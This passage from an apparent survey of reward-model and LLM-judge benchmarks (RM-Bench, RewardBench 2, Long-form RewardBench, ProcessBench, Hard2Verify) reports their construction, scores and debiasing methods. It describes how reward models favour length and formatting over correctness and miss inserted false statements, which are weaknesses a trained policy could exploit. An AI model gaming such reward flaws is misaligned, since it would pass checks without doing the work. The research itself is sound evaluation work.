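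Summarizing an answer also removes some of its reasoning. One mathematics item asks where the function tan(arccos(x²)) is defined. The right answer is everywhere from −1 to 1 except 0, because arccos(0) is π/2, where the tangent is undefined. The Markdown version states where the tangent is undefined, works out which values the arccosine can take, and concludes that only π/2 must be excluded. The concise version, as printed, starts from the condition that arccos(x²) must not equal π/2 and solves it. A grader without an answer key could reasonably trust the longer derivation more, since it offers more to check. The long wrong answer also has a derivation, but it mistakenly excludes x² = 1 instead of x² = 0.

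The labels are still correct after the rewriting, since the summary still reaches the right answer and the long response is still wrong. But hard accuracy isn't a pure test of style against substance. In chat, a typical hard comparison is between a correct 40-token answer and a reply of more than 400 tokens that contains an inserted error but may otherwise be accurate. Like the choice between the thin paragraph and the long history with one wrong date, this is a case where ranking correctness strictly first is hardest to defend.

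In code, the concise version is still three quarters as long as the Markdown version and has to contain the whole program, yet hard accuracy is only 30.7%. Lost content therefore explains less of the low accuracy there.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, lengthened answers instead of shortening them. For grade-school mathematics problems, they collected correct answers of about 171 words and incorrect ones of about 184, then had a language model expand the correct ones to about 477 words. They compared how often a reward model preferred each version of the correct answer to the same incorrect one. Length affected all five reward models they tested. An older model based on DeBERTa, a small language model from before the chatbot era, chose the correct answer more often when it was longer. Several newer ones, from model families whose developers had curated the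 training data to counter a preference for length, chose it less often. A reward model's response to length can therefore go in either direction, and it is not just a sensible reaction to missing steps.

### Scores since 2024

The highest scores come from the Skywork-Reward-V2 models of Liu, Zeng and colleagues, which differ mainly in the language model they start from.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
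| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V2 on Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| V2 on Llama-3.2-3B | 91.5 | 84.1 | 67.8 |
| V2 on Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| V2 on Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| V2 on Llama-3.1-8B, experimental version | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

All three accuracies rose together, so these models are less swayed by style and also better at picking the correct answer when the styles match. But Land and Bikel suspected the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of contamination, and it scores higher than the Qwen version of the same size by 9 points on normal comparisons and 16 on hard ones. A better starting model could explain the gap, but the Qwen version's 70.1% still seems a safer guide to what the training data can achieve.

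Size alone doesn't help much. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, with 70 billion parameters, led the older RewardBench in late 2025. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) found that it scored 92.8, 79.7 and 52.4% on RM-Bench.

The Skywork paper lists only overall averages for LLM judges. GPT-4o scored 73.1%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 74.5%, and RM-R1, a 32-billion-parameter judge built on a reasoning model, scored 83.9%. As the SOLAR case shows, such averages can hide large differences in how style affects a model's judgments.

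As with JudgeBench, papers differ in how they average. InternLM2-20B has a hard accuracy of 50.7% in the RM-Bench paper and 62.8% in the Skywork paper. Pooling all the pairs, instead of weighting the four parts equally, raises the original result to about 62%, because mathematics, where this model was unusually good, then gets 40% of the weight. An apparent improvement of 12 points can therefore come from the averaging alone.

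### Removing the preference for style

The simplest correction subtracts a length penalty from the reward model's score. Shinoda and his co-workers tested two versions on the reward model FsfairX. A fixed penalty of one point per 1,000 characters raised hard accuracy from 49.8 to 59.6% and lowered easy accuracy from 88.4 to 82.4%. The other version estimates how scores depend on length and subtracts the estimated effect. It raised hard accuracy to 80.1% but lowered easy accuracy to 59.6%, so FsfairX, like SOLAR, now did worse on easy comparisons than on hard ones. On a second reward model, GRM, the same method changed easy, normal and hard accuracy from 86.7, 71.5 and 45.7% to 69.5, 70.2 and 67.0%. The simplified model predicts almost exactly these accuracies for a bonus of zero.

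To avoid this trade-off, Shinoda and colleagues looked for individual neurons whose activity rises or falls with any of five surface features: length, number of paragraphs, words shared with the question, exclamation marks and bold type. During scoring, they fixed those neurons, less than 2% of the total, at their median values. The method avoided the trade-off mostly because it had little effect. Easy accuracy hardly changed, and hard accuracy rose by 1.9 points on GRM and fell by 0.8 on FsfairX.

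*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also intervenes during scoring, but on patterns spread across many neurons. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal state into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. A language model wrote 500 answers in Markdown, then copied them without the markup. The team identified the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the markup and rebuilt the internal state with those features set to zero. Hard accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models. Most of the candidate features were in the first few layers, which suggests that the reward models detect formatting early, as a surface property of the text.

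Another approach changes the training data. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained a reward model from Google's Gemma 2 9B on about 75,000 preference pairs and then estimated how each pair affected its style bias. They sampled many slightly altered copies of the trained model and recorded each copy's loss on every training pair and on RM-Bench. If the copies that do better on a particular training pair also tend to do better on hard comparisons, giving that pair more weight should improve hard accuracy. The measure of this effect, called a susceptibility, is

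susceptibility = −Cov(loss on the RM-Bench split, loss on the pair − average training loss)

where Cov is the covariance across the copies. The team then solved for the set of weights that should raise the loss on easy comparisons and lower it on hard ones, and retrained the model with those weights. For the 5% of pairs with negative weights, they swapped the chosen and rejected answers.

This method explicitly trades easy accuracy for hard accuracy. Hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6% and normal accuracy from 70.6% to 69.1%. In chat, the model became nearly neutral to style, with 65.5% accuracy on easy pairs and 65.9% on hard ones. In code, hard accuracy stayed at 29%. On harmless prompts that sound alarming, easy accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% because the model now scored short refusals too highly.

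Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced most of the drop in accuracy on easy comparisons to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer beats a much shorter refusal. The calculation had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27 because it treated them as training the model to prefer longer answers. Resetting their weights to 1 shrank the drop from 44 points to 13 without reducing the gain on hard comparisons. A second set of weights, calculated with separate targets for each subject, also avoided most of the drop. With these weights, accuracy rose 10.2 points on hard comparisons and fell 5.6 on easy ones, but it also fell 4.3 points on RewardBench 2. Both results may be better than they would be on new data, since the team used RM-Bench to calculate the weights as well as to test them.

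*BiasReducer* is the cheapest of these methods to apply to a new set of answers. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, change only the reward model's last layer, a list of numbers w that turns the internal state into a score. For each of several attributes, such as length, formatting, confidence and flattery, they find a direction C in the internal state that varies with the attribute, and then subtract part of w's component along it:

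new w = w − λ · (w·C / C·C) · C

The method uses the largest strength λ that doesn't reduce accuracy on ordinary preference pairs too much. For each new data set, it picks up to four attributes that strongly affect the scores, without using the correctness labels. Average hard accuracy over five reward models rose from 52.5% to 60.8%, and each model gained between 5 and 13 points. The main results don't include easy or normal accuracy, so they can't show whether the method made the reward models less biased or just made them score short answers higher. Other results are somewhat reassuring. When the team trained two small language models with an edited reward model, the answers were shorter than with the original one, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated their quality higher in one case and about the same in the other.

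| Method | Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed length penalty | FsfairX | −6.0 | +1.4 | +9.7 |
| Estimated length effect | FsfairX | −28.8 | −1.6 | +30.3 |
| Estimated length effect | GRM | −17.2 | −1.3 | +21.3 |
| Fixing neurons | GRM | −0.5 | +0.4 | +1.9 |
| SteerRM | Tulu-3-8B-RM | −5.5 | −0.2 | +10.3 |
| Reweighting, three targets | Gemma 2 9B | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 |
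| Reweighting, fifteen targets | Gemma 2 9B | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 |
| BiasReducer | average of five | not given | not given | +8.3 |

The changes are in percentage points. The SteerRM row shows its best result among the six models in the main experiment, as quoted by Wang, Donoway and Murfet.

Wherever both numbers are available, every method that substantially raised hard accuracy also lowered easy accuracy. The gain is often larger than the loss, but this can happen without the model getting any better at detecting errors. When the style bonus shrinks, hard pairs in which the right answer had a modest lead on substance become correct, and easy pairs in which it trailed modestly become wrong. In any reward model with normal accuracy above 50%, the right answer leads more often than it trails, so the model will usually gain more than it loses. Normal accuracy is a better sign of progress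 in detecting errors, and none of these methods changed it by more than 1.6 points. The only models here with a large gain in normal accuracy are the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, whose developers had people and language models recheck a huge collection of preference labels.

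## RewardBench 2 and Long-form RewardBench: false statements in ordinary answers

Most questions people ask a chatbot have no answer key, and a single false statement can spoil an otherwise good reply. The first RewardBench barely tested for such errors. RewardBench 2 tests for them in one of its six parts, and Long-form RewardBench inserts false statements into answers of up to 8,000 tokens to see which ones reward models miss.

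### How the first RewardBench became too easy

Lambert and colleagues assembled the 2,985 pairs of answers in the first RewardBench from 23 smaller sets in 2024. Almost half of the pairs tested correctness. Of these, 984 compared a working program with a buggy one, and 447 compared a right solution to a mathematics problem with a wrong one. The rest covered safety and general chat. Many chat pairs were easy because they compared an answer from a strong model with one from a much weaker model, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Alpaca 7B. The eleven highest-ranked models in the paper all scored above 96% on ordinary chat.

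The correctness pairs were also easy. ArmoRM, the best reward model in the paper, scored 97.3% on programs and mathematics combined. By contrast, most scalar models did no better than chance on JudgeBench's coding pairs.

According to *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025*, the best overall score on the original RewardBench rose from 86% at launch in March 2024 to over 95% that December. Some of this rise may not reflect better judgment. Right and wrong mathematics solutions presented their final answers differently, one kind in a box and the other under a heading, so a reward model could tell them apart by format. In parts of the harder chat section, GPT-4 had chosen which answer counted as better, which gave an advantage to reward models trained on GPT-4's choices. Zhilin Wang, who wrote the review, guesses that only about 95% of the labels are right, in which case a reward model could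 score above that only by agreeing with wrong labels.

### One right answer among four

Malik and colleagues took about 70% of RewardBench 2's 1,865 prompts from unpublished conversations that chatbot users had agreed to share. They also checked the prompts for overlap with twenty widely used test sets, so a model is less likely to have seen them in training.

| Part | Items | What makes an answer right | Source of the label |
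| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factuality | 475 | It has no factual errors | Agreement between two language models |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | Programs, then a check by hand |
| Mathematics | 183 | It reaches the correct result | Majority vote among models, then a check by hand |
| Safety | 450 | It refuses or helps as the case requires | Written criteria and a check by hand |
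| Focus | 495 | It answers the question asked | Rejected answers respond to an altered question |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several correct answers | Written and checked by hand |

In every part except Ties, the reward model must score one right answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six parts, so factuality and mathematics together make up a third of it.

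Scores on RewardBench 2 are about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B at 95.1% on the original and 76.5% on RewardBench 2. The format alone could explain about half of that drop, since a reward model that wins 95.1% of single comparisons would win three independent ones in a row only 86% of the time. The instruction-following part also lowers the average. INF-ORM scored 41.9% on it and averaged 83.4% on the other five parts. According to *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025*, constraints this strict are rarely useful in practice. The lower scores therefore don't mean that factual errors became 20 points harder to detect.

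### Errors that two models can agree on

To make the factuality items, Malik and colleagues had nine language models answer everyday questions. For each prompt, the team collected normal answers and others written under a system prompt that told the models to make subtle factual errors. GPT-4o sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate ones, and the team combined one accurate answer with three inaccurate ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of the four. If its choice differed from the answer GPT-4o had marked as accurate, the team discarded the item, which removed around 30% of the items.

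The paper's main text describes this as two models grading each answer independently. The appendix gives more detail and describes a weaker second check, in which Claude picks the best of four answers. Claude's choice is evidence that the answer is better than the other three, but that answer could still contain an error.

As is usual when labels depend on agreement between models, the procedure also misses errors that both models share and discards items on which they disagree. Some of the discarded 30% presumably had bad labels, but others may have contained the errors that are hardest to detect. The remaining items favor mistakes that two models from 2024 and early 2025 could detect.

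*Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025* describes an item in which the chosen answer left out the word "married", which the prompt required, while the rejected answers included it. The review also warns that labels made by language models can favor judges from the same family. Controlled experiments by Malik and colleagues give this warning some support. They trained reward models from five base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using either the Tulu or the Skywork preference data. The best factuality scores ranged from 69.1% to 75.4% with the Tulu data and from 60.2% to 63.2% with the Skywork data. GPT-4o made both the choices in the Tulu data and the first round of factuality labels, so some of the advantage could come from learning GPT-4o's judgments about what is accurate. But the Tulu set is also more than three times as large, so its size or variety may explain the gap instead.

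Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 73.3% on factuality when tested as a judge, even though it had picked the answer labelled as right on every item that survived the check. The most likely explanation is that the question changed. During construction, the prompt asked which answer was most accurate. In the test, the judges either chose the best of the four answers or rated each one separately from 1 to 10, and Malik and colleagues reported whichever method worked better. A judge that can identify the most accurate answer when asked may still choose a different one for its other qualities when asked for the best.

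### Do requested errors give themselves away?

The factuality part combines 213 cases with natural errors and 269 with requested ones. (The total of 482 is seven more than the final number of items, so the team probably removed a few later.) Before choosing this mixture, Malik and colleagues compared versions of the test and found that the one with only natural errors was hardest for reward models. They concluded that reward models are good at detecting requested errors, but used both kinds because natural errors alone would have left too few items.

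One possible reason is that errors made on request leave traces in the text. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) contains an unintended example. A language model was asked to insert errors into a short text about the Fourth of July, and in the mildest version it moved the adoption of the Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 5, 1776. But the text still calls the holiday the Fourth of July and says Congress had voted for independence "two days earlier, on July 2". A judge could spot the error without knowing any history, because the dates contradict each other. Someone who believed the wrong date would probably have written a consistent text.

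Even if requested errors left no traces, natural errors could still be harder to detect, because they tend to occur where models lack knowledge, and a reward model built from a similar language model may lack it too. A model told to make a mistake can instead falsify a fact that every judge has learned, such as the number of innings in a cricket match. Separating the two explanations would require natural and requested errors about the same facts.

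Gharsallah and colleagues compared errors made by a language model with errors written by human experts. Two evaluators, who didn't know which were which, judged which altered answer in each of 80 pairs better matched the intended severity. They had no clear preference in 82.5% of cases, which suggests that a model can insert errors about as well as a person. But the experts were also making mistakes on request, so the comparison can't show whether inserted errors resemble the ones that models make unprompted. The evaluators' individual verdicts also matched each other only slightly more often than expected by chance.

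This makes high scores on inserted errors harder to interpret than low ones. A low score means the reward model failed at what is probably the easier task, but a high score could come from detecting inconsistencies, changes in tone or the falsehoods themselves.

### Several right answers

The Ties part covers questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers. A reward model shouldn't have a strong preference among them, but it should score all of them above "pink". Two quantities matter:

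margin = lowest score of a right answer − highest score of a wrong answer

spread = highest score of a right answer − lowest score of a right answer

The Ties score is a weighted combination of two checks. The first is whether every right answer outscores every wrong one (a margin above zero), and the second is whether the margin is larger than the spread. Ai2, the research institute behind RewardBench 2, says the aim is to separate right answers from wrong ones more strongly than right answers from each other.

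Suppose a reward model gives "red" 3.1, "green" 2.9, "violet" 2.2 and "pink" 1.5. All three right answers outscore the wrong one, so the ranking is correct. But the margin is 2.2 − 1.5 = 0.7, and the spread is 3.1 − 2.2 = 0.9, so the model fails the second check. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, "red" would beat "violet" 71% of the time, while "violet" would beat "pink" 67% of the time. A policy model trained on these scores would gain more from switching from "violet" to "red" than from correcting "pink" to "violet", and might end up always answering "red". Pairwise accuracy can't detect this because it ignores the size of the score differences.

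*Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025* questions whether a reward model trained on pairs should meet this condition. Bradley-Terry training doesn't teach a model to give equally good answers equal scores unless the data contain such cases. The condition also gets harder to meet as the number of right answers grows, because the spread depends on the highest and lowest scores, and some items have more than 30 answers. A reward model that fails isn't necessarily bad at recognizing errors. Some later users have left Ties out. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a study of judges that use written criteria, keeps only the other 1,763 items because Ties doesn't fit its method.

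### Facts and mathematics need different strengths

| Judge or reward model | Type | Factuality | Mathematics | All six parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 84.6 | 77.6 | 84.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 79.9 | 77.0 | 78.4 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 74.1 | 69.9 | 76.5 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | Judge | 87.2 | 72.7 | 82.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Judge | 82.7 | 74.9 | 76.5 |
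| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | 75.5 | 89.8 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Judge | 67.4 | 85.2 | 77.7 |

These results come from the main table in Malik and colleagues' paper. The statement in its introduction that leading models score below 70% in mathematics is out of date. Sampling error for a score near 80% is about ±4 points on factuality and ±6 on mathematics.

Gemini 2.5 Pro leads Skywork's Llama model by 12 points in mathematics and trails it by 9 on factuality. As on JudgeBench, reasoning at length seems to help most where a judge can work out the answer, which would explain Gemini's lead in mathematics. For example, a judge can use arithmetic alone to reject all three wrong answers to a question about what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. All three call the triangle obtuse, and two state that 80° is greater than 90°.

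The factuality result is stranger, because a model with 8 billion parameters is unlikely to know more about the world than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The factuality part must therefore measure something else as well. The Skywork model may be better at noticing traces of requested errors, or may agree more with the two labelling models. Contamination is another possible explanation, since Land and Bikel suspected it in this model. Skywork's Qwen version leads Gemini by only 4 points, which is within sampling error. None of this proves that the 84.6% is wrong, but the score shouldn't count as evidence that a small scalar model is a better fact checker.

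Malik and colleagues' own reward models help separate the effects of training data and base model. The base model mattered most in mathematics, where reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 reached 71.6%, slightly above the 69.9% of one built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Size helped on factuality, where the Llama reward model trained on the same combined data scored 74.3% with 8 billion parameters and 81.3% with 70 billion. This is what one would expect if larger models remember more facts. Factuality scores also tracked how well a reward model chose among sampled answers more closely than scores on any other part of the benchmark did.

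LLM judges' scores depend heavily on how researchers run them. In June 2025, Zhilin Wang found Gemini 2.5 Pro listed at 53.4% in mathematics, far behind the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash at 81.1%, and thought this hard to believe. The later table lists Pro at 89.8% and Flash at 85.2%. A difference in mathematical ability between the two models can't explain Pro's 36-point rise, which could have come from a different model version or different settings.

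RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, is still in use in late 2026. Wang and colleagues used it as one of the tests for their diffusion reward models, published in September. A Stanford University archive of RewardBench 2 results for 188 models lists the test as not yet saturated.

### One false statement in a long answer

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* that answers in RewardBench 2 average about 300 tokens. Huang and colleagues built Long-form RewardBench to see how reward models judge much longer answers. Most of it tests general quality. For that part, GPT-4o wrote criteria for each task and scored the answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed that the chosen answer was better than three others. Chen and colleagues criticize this as circular because it measures LLM judges against the opinions of other LLM judges.

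The criticism doesn't apply to two parts of the work. One is a set of 458 pairs of mathematics solutions, averaging about 6,000 tokens and labelled by checking the result. Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the right solution in 90.2% of these pairs, and most scalar models got around 70%. Huang and colleagues argue that scalar models can't do much better because they write no reasoning. But Skywork's V2 model with 3 billion parameters scored 78.7%, about the same as GPT-4.1. The related 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which is suspected of contamination, scored only 71.7%, though it had been 8 points ahead of the smaller model on the mathematics part of RewardBench 2. This is what one would expect if the older test had leaked into the larger model's training data, but it isn't proof, because the two tests differ in more than age.

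The second part is a needle-in-a-haystack test, named after experiments in which a model must find one sentence in a long document. Huang and colleagues took 100 prompts and had Gemini 2.5 write answers of eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. GPT-4o then wrote a false statement that fit the surrounding text and a similar true one. The team inserted the true statement into the chosen answer and the false one into the rejected answer, at the same position. The two answers were otherwise identical, so a reward model could not tell them apart by length, layout or author. Another set used harmful statements instead of false ones.

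The number of insertions grew with length, from one in the shortest answers to eight in the longest. The paper doesn't make it entirely clear whether each pair contained one error or several, but the total number of pairs suggests one. There are 1 + 2 + ... + 8 = 36 combinations of length and position, and 100 prompts × 36 combinations × 2 kinds of error is 7,200, the number of pairs reported. Each combination would then have 100 pairs per kind of error. For an accuracy near 50%, the sampling error would be about ±10 points, so only the broad patterns are reliable.

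Huang and colleagues tested one LLM judge, GPT-4o, and one scalar model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. The patterns differed:

| | Effect of length | Effect of position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | Most accurate at 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, then generally worse | Better near the beginning and the end, worse in the middle |
| Scalar Skywork model | Little effect | Better near the end |

GPT-4o's pattern matches an older finding that language models use information in the middle of a long text less well than information at the beginning or end. GPT-4o had written the false statements itself, so it presumably knew most of the facts involved. When it missed an error, it probably failed to notice it rather than lacking the relevant knowledge.

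Huang and colleagues suggest that training causes this pattern in the scalar model. Both answers in a training pair follow the same prompt, so the texts differ only in their later part, and the model may learn to give that part more weight. The design of the score may also contribute, since a scalar model computes its score from its internal state at the end of the answer. Whatever the cause, a false claim in the opening paragraph of a long answer would affect this model's score less reliably than the same claim in the last paragraph, which many readers never reach.

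Two models from 2024 can't represent all judges and scalar models. Huang and colleagues tested one possible cause more broadly by training several reward models on preference data of different lengths. The scalar models did about equally well on long answers whatever the length of their training data, while the generative ones did better after training on longer texts. GPT-4o may therefore struggle with long answers partly because its training lacked long examples.

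### Longer reports and closer reading

Later tests only partly confirm that longer answers are harder to judge. Chen and colleagues collected expert judgments on outputs ranging from research reports to fiction, with an average length of about 9,250 tokens. They sorted the outputs in each collection into four groups by length and tested four strong judges without giving them criteria or reference answers. Accuracy generally fell with length on one collection of research reports, on scientific surveys and on solutions with a definite final answer. On another collection of research reports, it was highest in the second-shortest group. It didn't fall on fiction and showed no clear trend on medical reviews. Longer solutions may belong to harder problems, so the declines aren't necessarily due to length. The needle-in-a-haystack test avoids this problem by using the same prompts at every length.

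A case from the same study shows how a long answer can hide an error that runs throughout. A user asked how Anthropic implemented Streamable HTTP, a way of sending data between programs. The answer was about 14,000 tokens long and mainly described a different Anthropic feature for streaming text. The judge Qwen3-Max gave it 8.85, while the human score was 5.37. The judge treated the two features as the same from the start, so a more careful reading might not have helped.

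*Time to REFLECT* (Leyao Wang, Yanan He and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the needle test. It used reports by research agents, language models that search for sources and write up what they find. A language model rewrote one passage of each report to introduce a specific fault, such as an unfaithful claim or missing evidence. Two people checked that the fault was present in the rewritten report and absent from the original, which left 200 pairs. Each judge scored the two reports separately and succeeded only if it gave the original a strictly higher score.

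The best judge, GPT-5.3-Codex, succeeded on 47.5% of the pairs, and on 51.8% of those with faithfulness errors. GPT-5.4 reached 38.0% overall and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 35.0%. These numbers aren't comparable with ordinary pairwise accuracy, where guessing would score 50%, because a judge fails here if it gives both reports the same score. A judge that always did so would score zero. Huang and colleagues found the same effect on their test, where GPT-4o scored 60.9% when it chose among the answers and 41.1% when it scored them one at a time. The low numbers therefore mean that a single fault often leaves a report's score unchanged, not that judges prefer faulty reports. This is still a serious problem for a developer who uses the scores as rewards, because training won't penalize the policy model for an error that doesn't lower the score.

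Scoring reports passage by passage, with a list of criteria, helped all four judges that the researchers tested this way:

| Judge | Whole report | Passage by passage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.5 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.5 | 45.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.0 | 55.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.5 | 56.9 |

The gains support the idea that judges miss many errors they could recognize. But GPT-5.4 gained only 2.8 points without the list of criteria, so dividing the text isn't enough if the judge isn't told what to look for. Dividing the text also made it harder for the judge to identify reports that had drifted from the user's question.

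Gharsallah and colleagues compared LLM judges with methods that check individual claims. They took 100 questions people had typed into Google, with reference answers of 250 to 700 characters, and made five versions of each answer, from a faithful paraphrase to one with most of its facts altered. A good method should give lower scores to versions with more errors. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which is −1 if scores always fall as errors increase. Six LLM judges had values between −0.70 and −0.86. A method that splits the answer into single claims and compares each with the reference answer reached −0.95 with GPT-4o-mini.

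The models differ, so that comparison alone doesn't show whether the method or the model made the difference. But Llama 3.3 70B was used with both methods. It reached −0.86 as a judge, and the result was −0.94 when it only split the answer into claims and a small specialized model did the comparison. These answers were only a paragraph long, so judging a text as a whole can obscure factual errors even in short texts. Every method in this experiment had a correct reference answer to compare against. Without one, a judge would have to know the facts or look them up, even if it divided the text into claims.

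## Hard2Verify and FormalRewardBench: errors in mathematical arguments

A judge can check much of a mathematical argument without looking anything up, because each step should follow from the problem, an earlier step or a known theorem. JudgeBench and RM-Bench include mathematics but label a solution only by its final answer. Hard2Verify and FormalRewardBench label the argument itself, Hard2Verify with step-by-step verdicts from people and FormalRewardBench mostly with verdicts from a program that checks proofs.

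### Right answers from unsound arguments

Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 correctly gives 1/4, but the same method turns 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3. A grader using an answer key would still accept the first solution, because the key contains only the final answer.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often solutions with the right final answer contain a wrong step. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics checked solutions by twelve open models step by step. The share was 3.5% on grade-school problems, 18.8% on the easier competition problems, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two sets of Olympiad-level problems. If developers had trained an outcome reward model on the hardest set, about half of its positive examples would have been flawed arguments. Proof tasks may have no final answer to check.

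### Labels for single steps

In ProcessBench, the judge must name the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. In one problem, the goal is to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. A model correctly subtracted 360° to get 208°, but its third step used the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and it answered 28 instead of 152.

The fourth step replaces cos(−28°) with cos 28°. The two are equal, but the step follows an earlier error. People can reasonably disagree about whether such a step is correct, so Zheng and colleagues asked only for the first error. Even then, the first three experts all agreed on only 47.8% of flawed solutions to the hardest problems. The team kept a solution if three of at most five experts agreed, which left 3,400 solutions and excluded about 30%.

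*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) labels every step in 6,216 solutions, with 83,456 labels in total. GPT-4o produced most of these solutions by rewriting a correct one to insert a particular kind of fault, such as a contradiction between two steps or a missing condition. One kind is a redundant step, which doesn't make a solution wrong, so PRMBench doesn't test only correctness. People scored 83.8 and the best models 68.8.

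Song and colleagues also had seven process reward models pick the best of eight solutions, and scored the picks by final answer. The models' accuracy had no clear relation to their PRMBench scores. Math-Shepherd, the weakest on PRMBench, picked right answers slightly more often than the strongest model. But all seven models' accuracies were between 72.7% and 75.1%, so there was little difference for PRMBench scores to predict.

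### A score that punishes leniency

Suppose a judge reads 100 steps, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. If it calls every step right, its accuracy is 90%. A judge that accepts 81 of the right steps and catches 5 of the wrong ones is more useful, but its accuracy is only 86%. Zheng and colleagues avoid this problem by taking the harmonic mean of two success rates:

balanced score = 2ab / (a + b)

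Here a is the share of correct items that the judge accepts, and b is the share of wrong items that it catches. The judge that accepts everything has a = 1 and b = 0, so its balanced score is 0. The other judge has a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, so its score is 0.64. A judge that flips a coin for each step scores 0.5.

On PRMBench, the process reward model ReasonEval-7B accepted 95.5% of correct steps but caught only 21.2% of wrong ones. The ordinary average of these numbers is 58.4%, which looks better than guessing, but the balanced score would be 34.7%.

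When the task is to name the first wrong step, b counts only exact matches. In 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini had a balanced score of 87.9% on ProcessBench, while GPT-4o scored 61.9% and the best existing process reward model scored 42.1%. Zheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on human step labels, and it scored 56.5%. Math-Shepherd, which learned from how often a step led to the right answer, scored 31.5%. The two models differ in more than their labels, but *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), which still uses ProcessBench, likewise reports a very low score for a process reward model trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels.

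### How Hard2Verify labels a proof

ProcessBench's solutions come from open models of 2024. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) covers the mistakes that much stronger models make on harder problems. Its 80 problems come from recent contests, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam, a North American contest for undergraduates. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions without access to tools. The team removed garbled solutions and those with a few very dense steps, which left 200 solutions with 1,860 steps in total. In 78.5% of cases the problem is open-ended, so a judge can't rely on knowing the final answer.

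Fifty-two annotators, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, labelled the steps. They could consult the official solutions. Grading one solution took about 90 minutes on average, and reviewing it took another hour. They marked 1,080 steps right and 780 wrong. The published percentages imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions were entirely correct. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 72 solutions, 4 of which were entirely correct.

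The labels are strict in two ways. A claim needs adequate support, so citing a lemma gets no credit if the solution hasn't justified the lemma or applies it improperly. A step that builds on an earlier error also counts as wrong, even if its own calculation is right. For example, if one step is 1 + 1 = 3 and the next adds 5 to get 8, both are wrong. Under this rule, the fourth step of the cosine solution would also be wrong.

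Steps that inherit an earlier error also count as wrong, and a flawed solution has about five wrong steps on average. A judge that misses the original mistake will probably also accept the steps that follow from it, so one oversight can produce several wrong labels. Pandit and colleagues therefore score judges on three tasks: labelling every step, deciding whether the whole solution is right, and naming the first wrong step.

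### What the judges missed

| Judge | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Balanced score, every step | Balanced score, first error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 94.4 | 78.7 | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 88.2 | 78.6 | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B (open) | 94.5 | 61.7 | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (open) | 97.4 | 47.7 | 64.0 | 50.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (closed) | 97.5 | 43.7 | 60.4 | 39.3 |
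| GPT-4.1 (closed) | 98.2 | 14.1 | 24.7 | 21.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (open) | 98.4 | 10.1 | 18.4 | 2.5 |
| UniversalPRM-7B (open process reward model) | 80.0 | 48.4 | 60.3 | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (open process reward model) | 89.5 | 22.1 | 35.5 | 37.3 |

The LLM judges in the table accept right steps at similar rates, between 88% and 98%. They differ mainly in how many wrong steps they catch. Weak judges call almost everything right, which plain accuracy would partly hide: a judge that accepted every step would be right 58% of the time. (The process reward models' percentages don't fit 42 right solutions out of 200, so Pandit and colleagues probably scored them on a different selection.)

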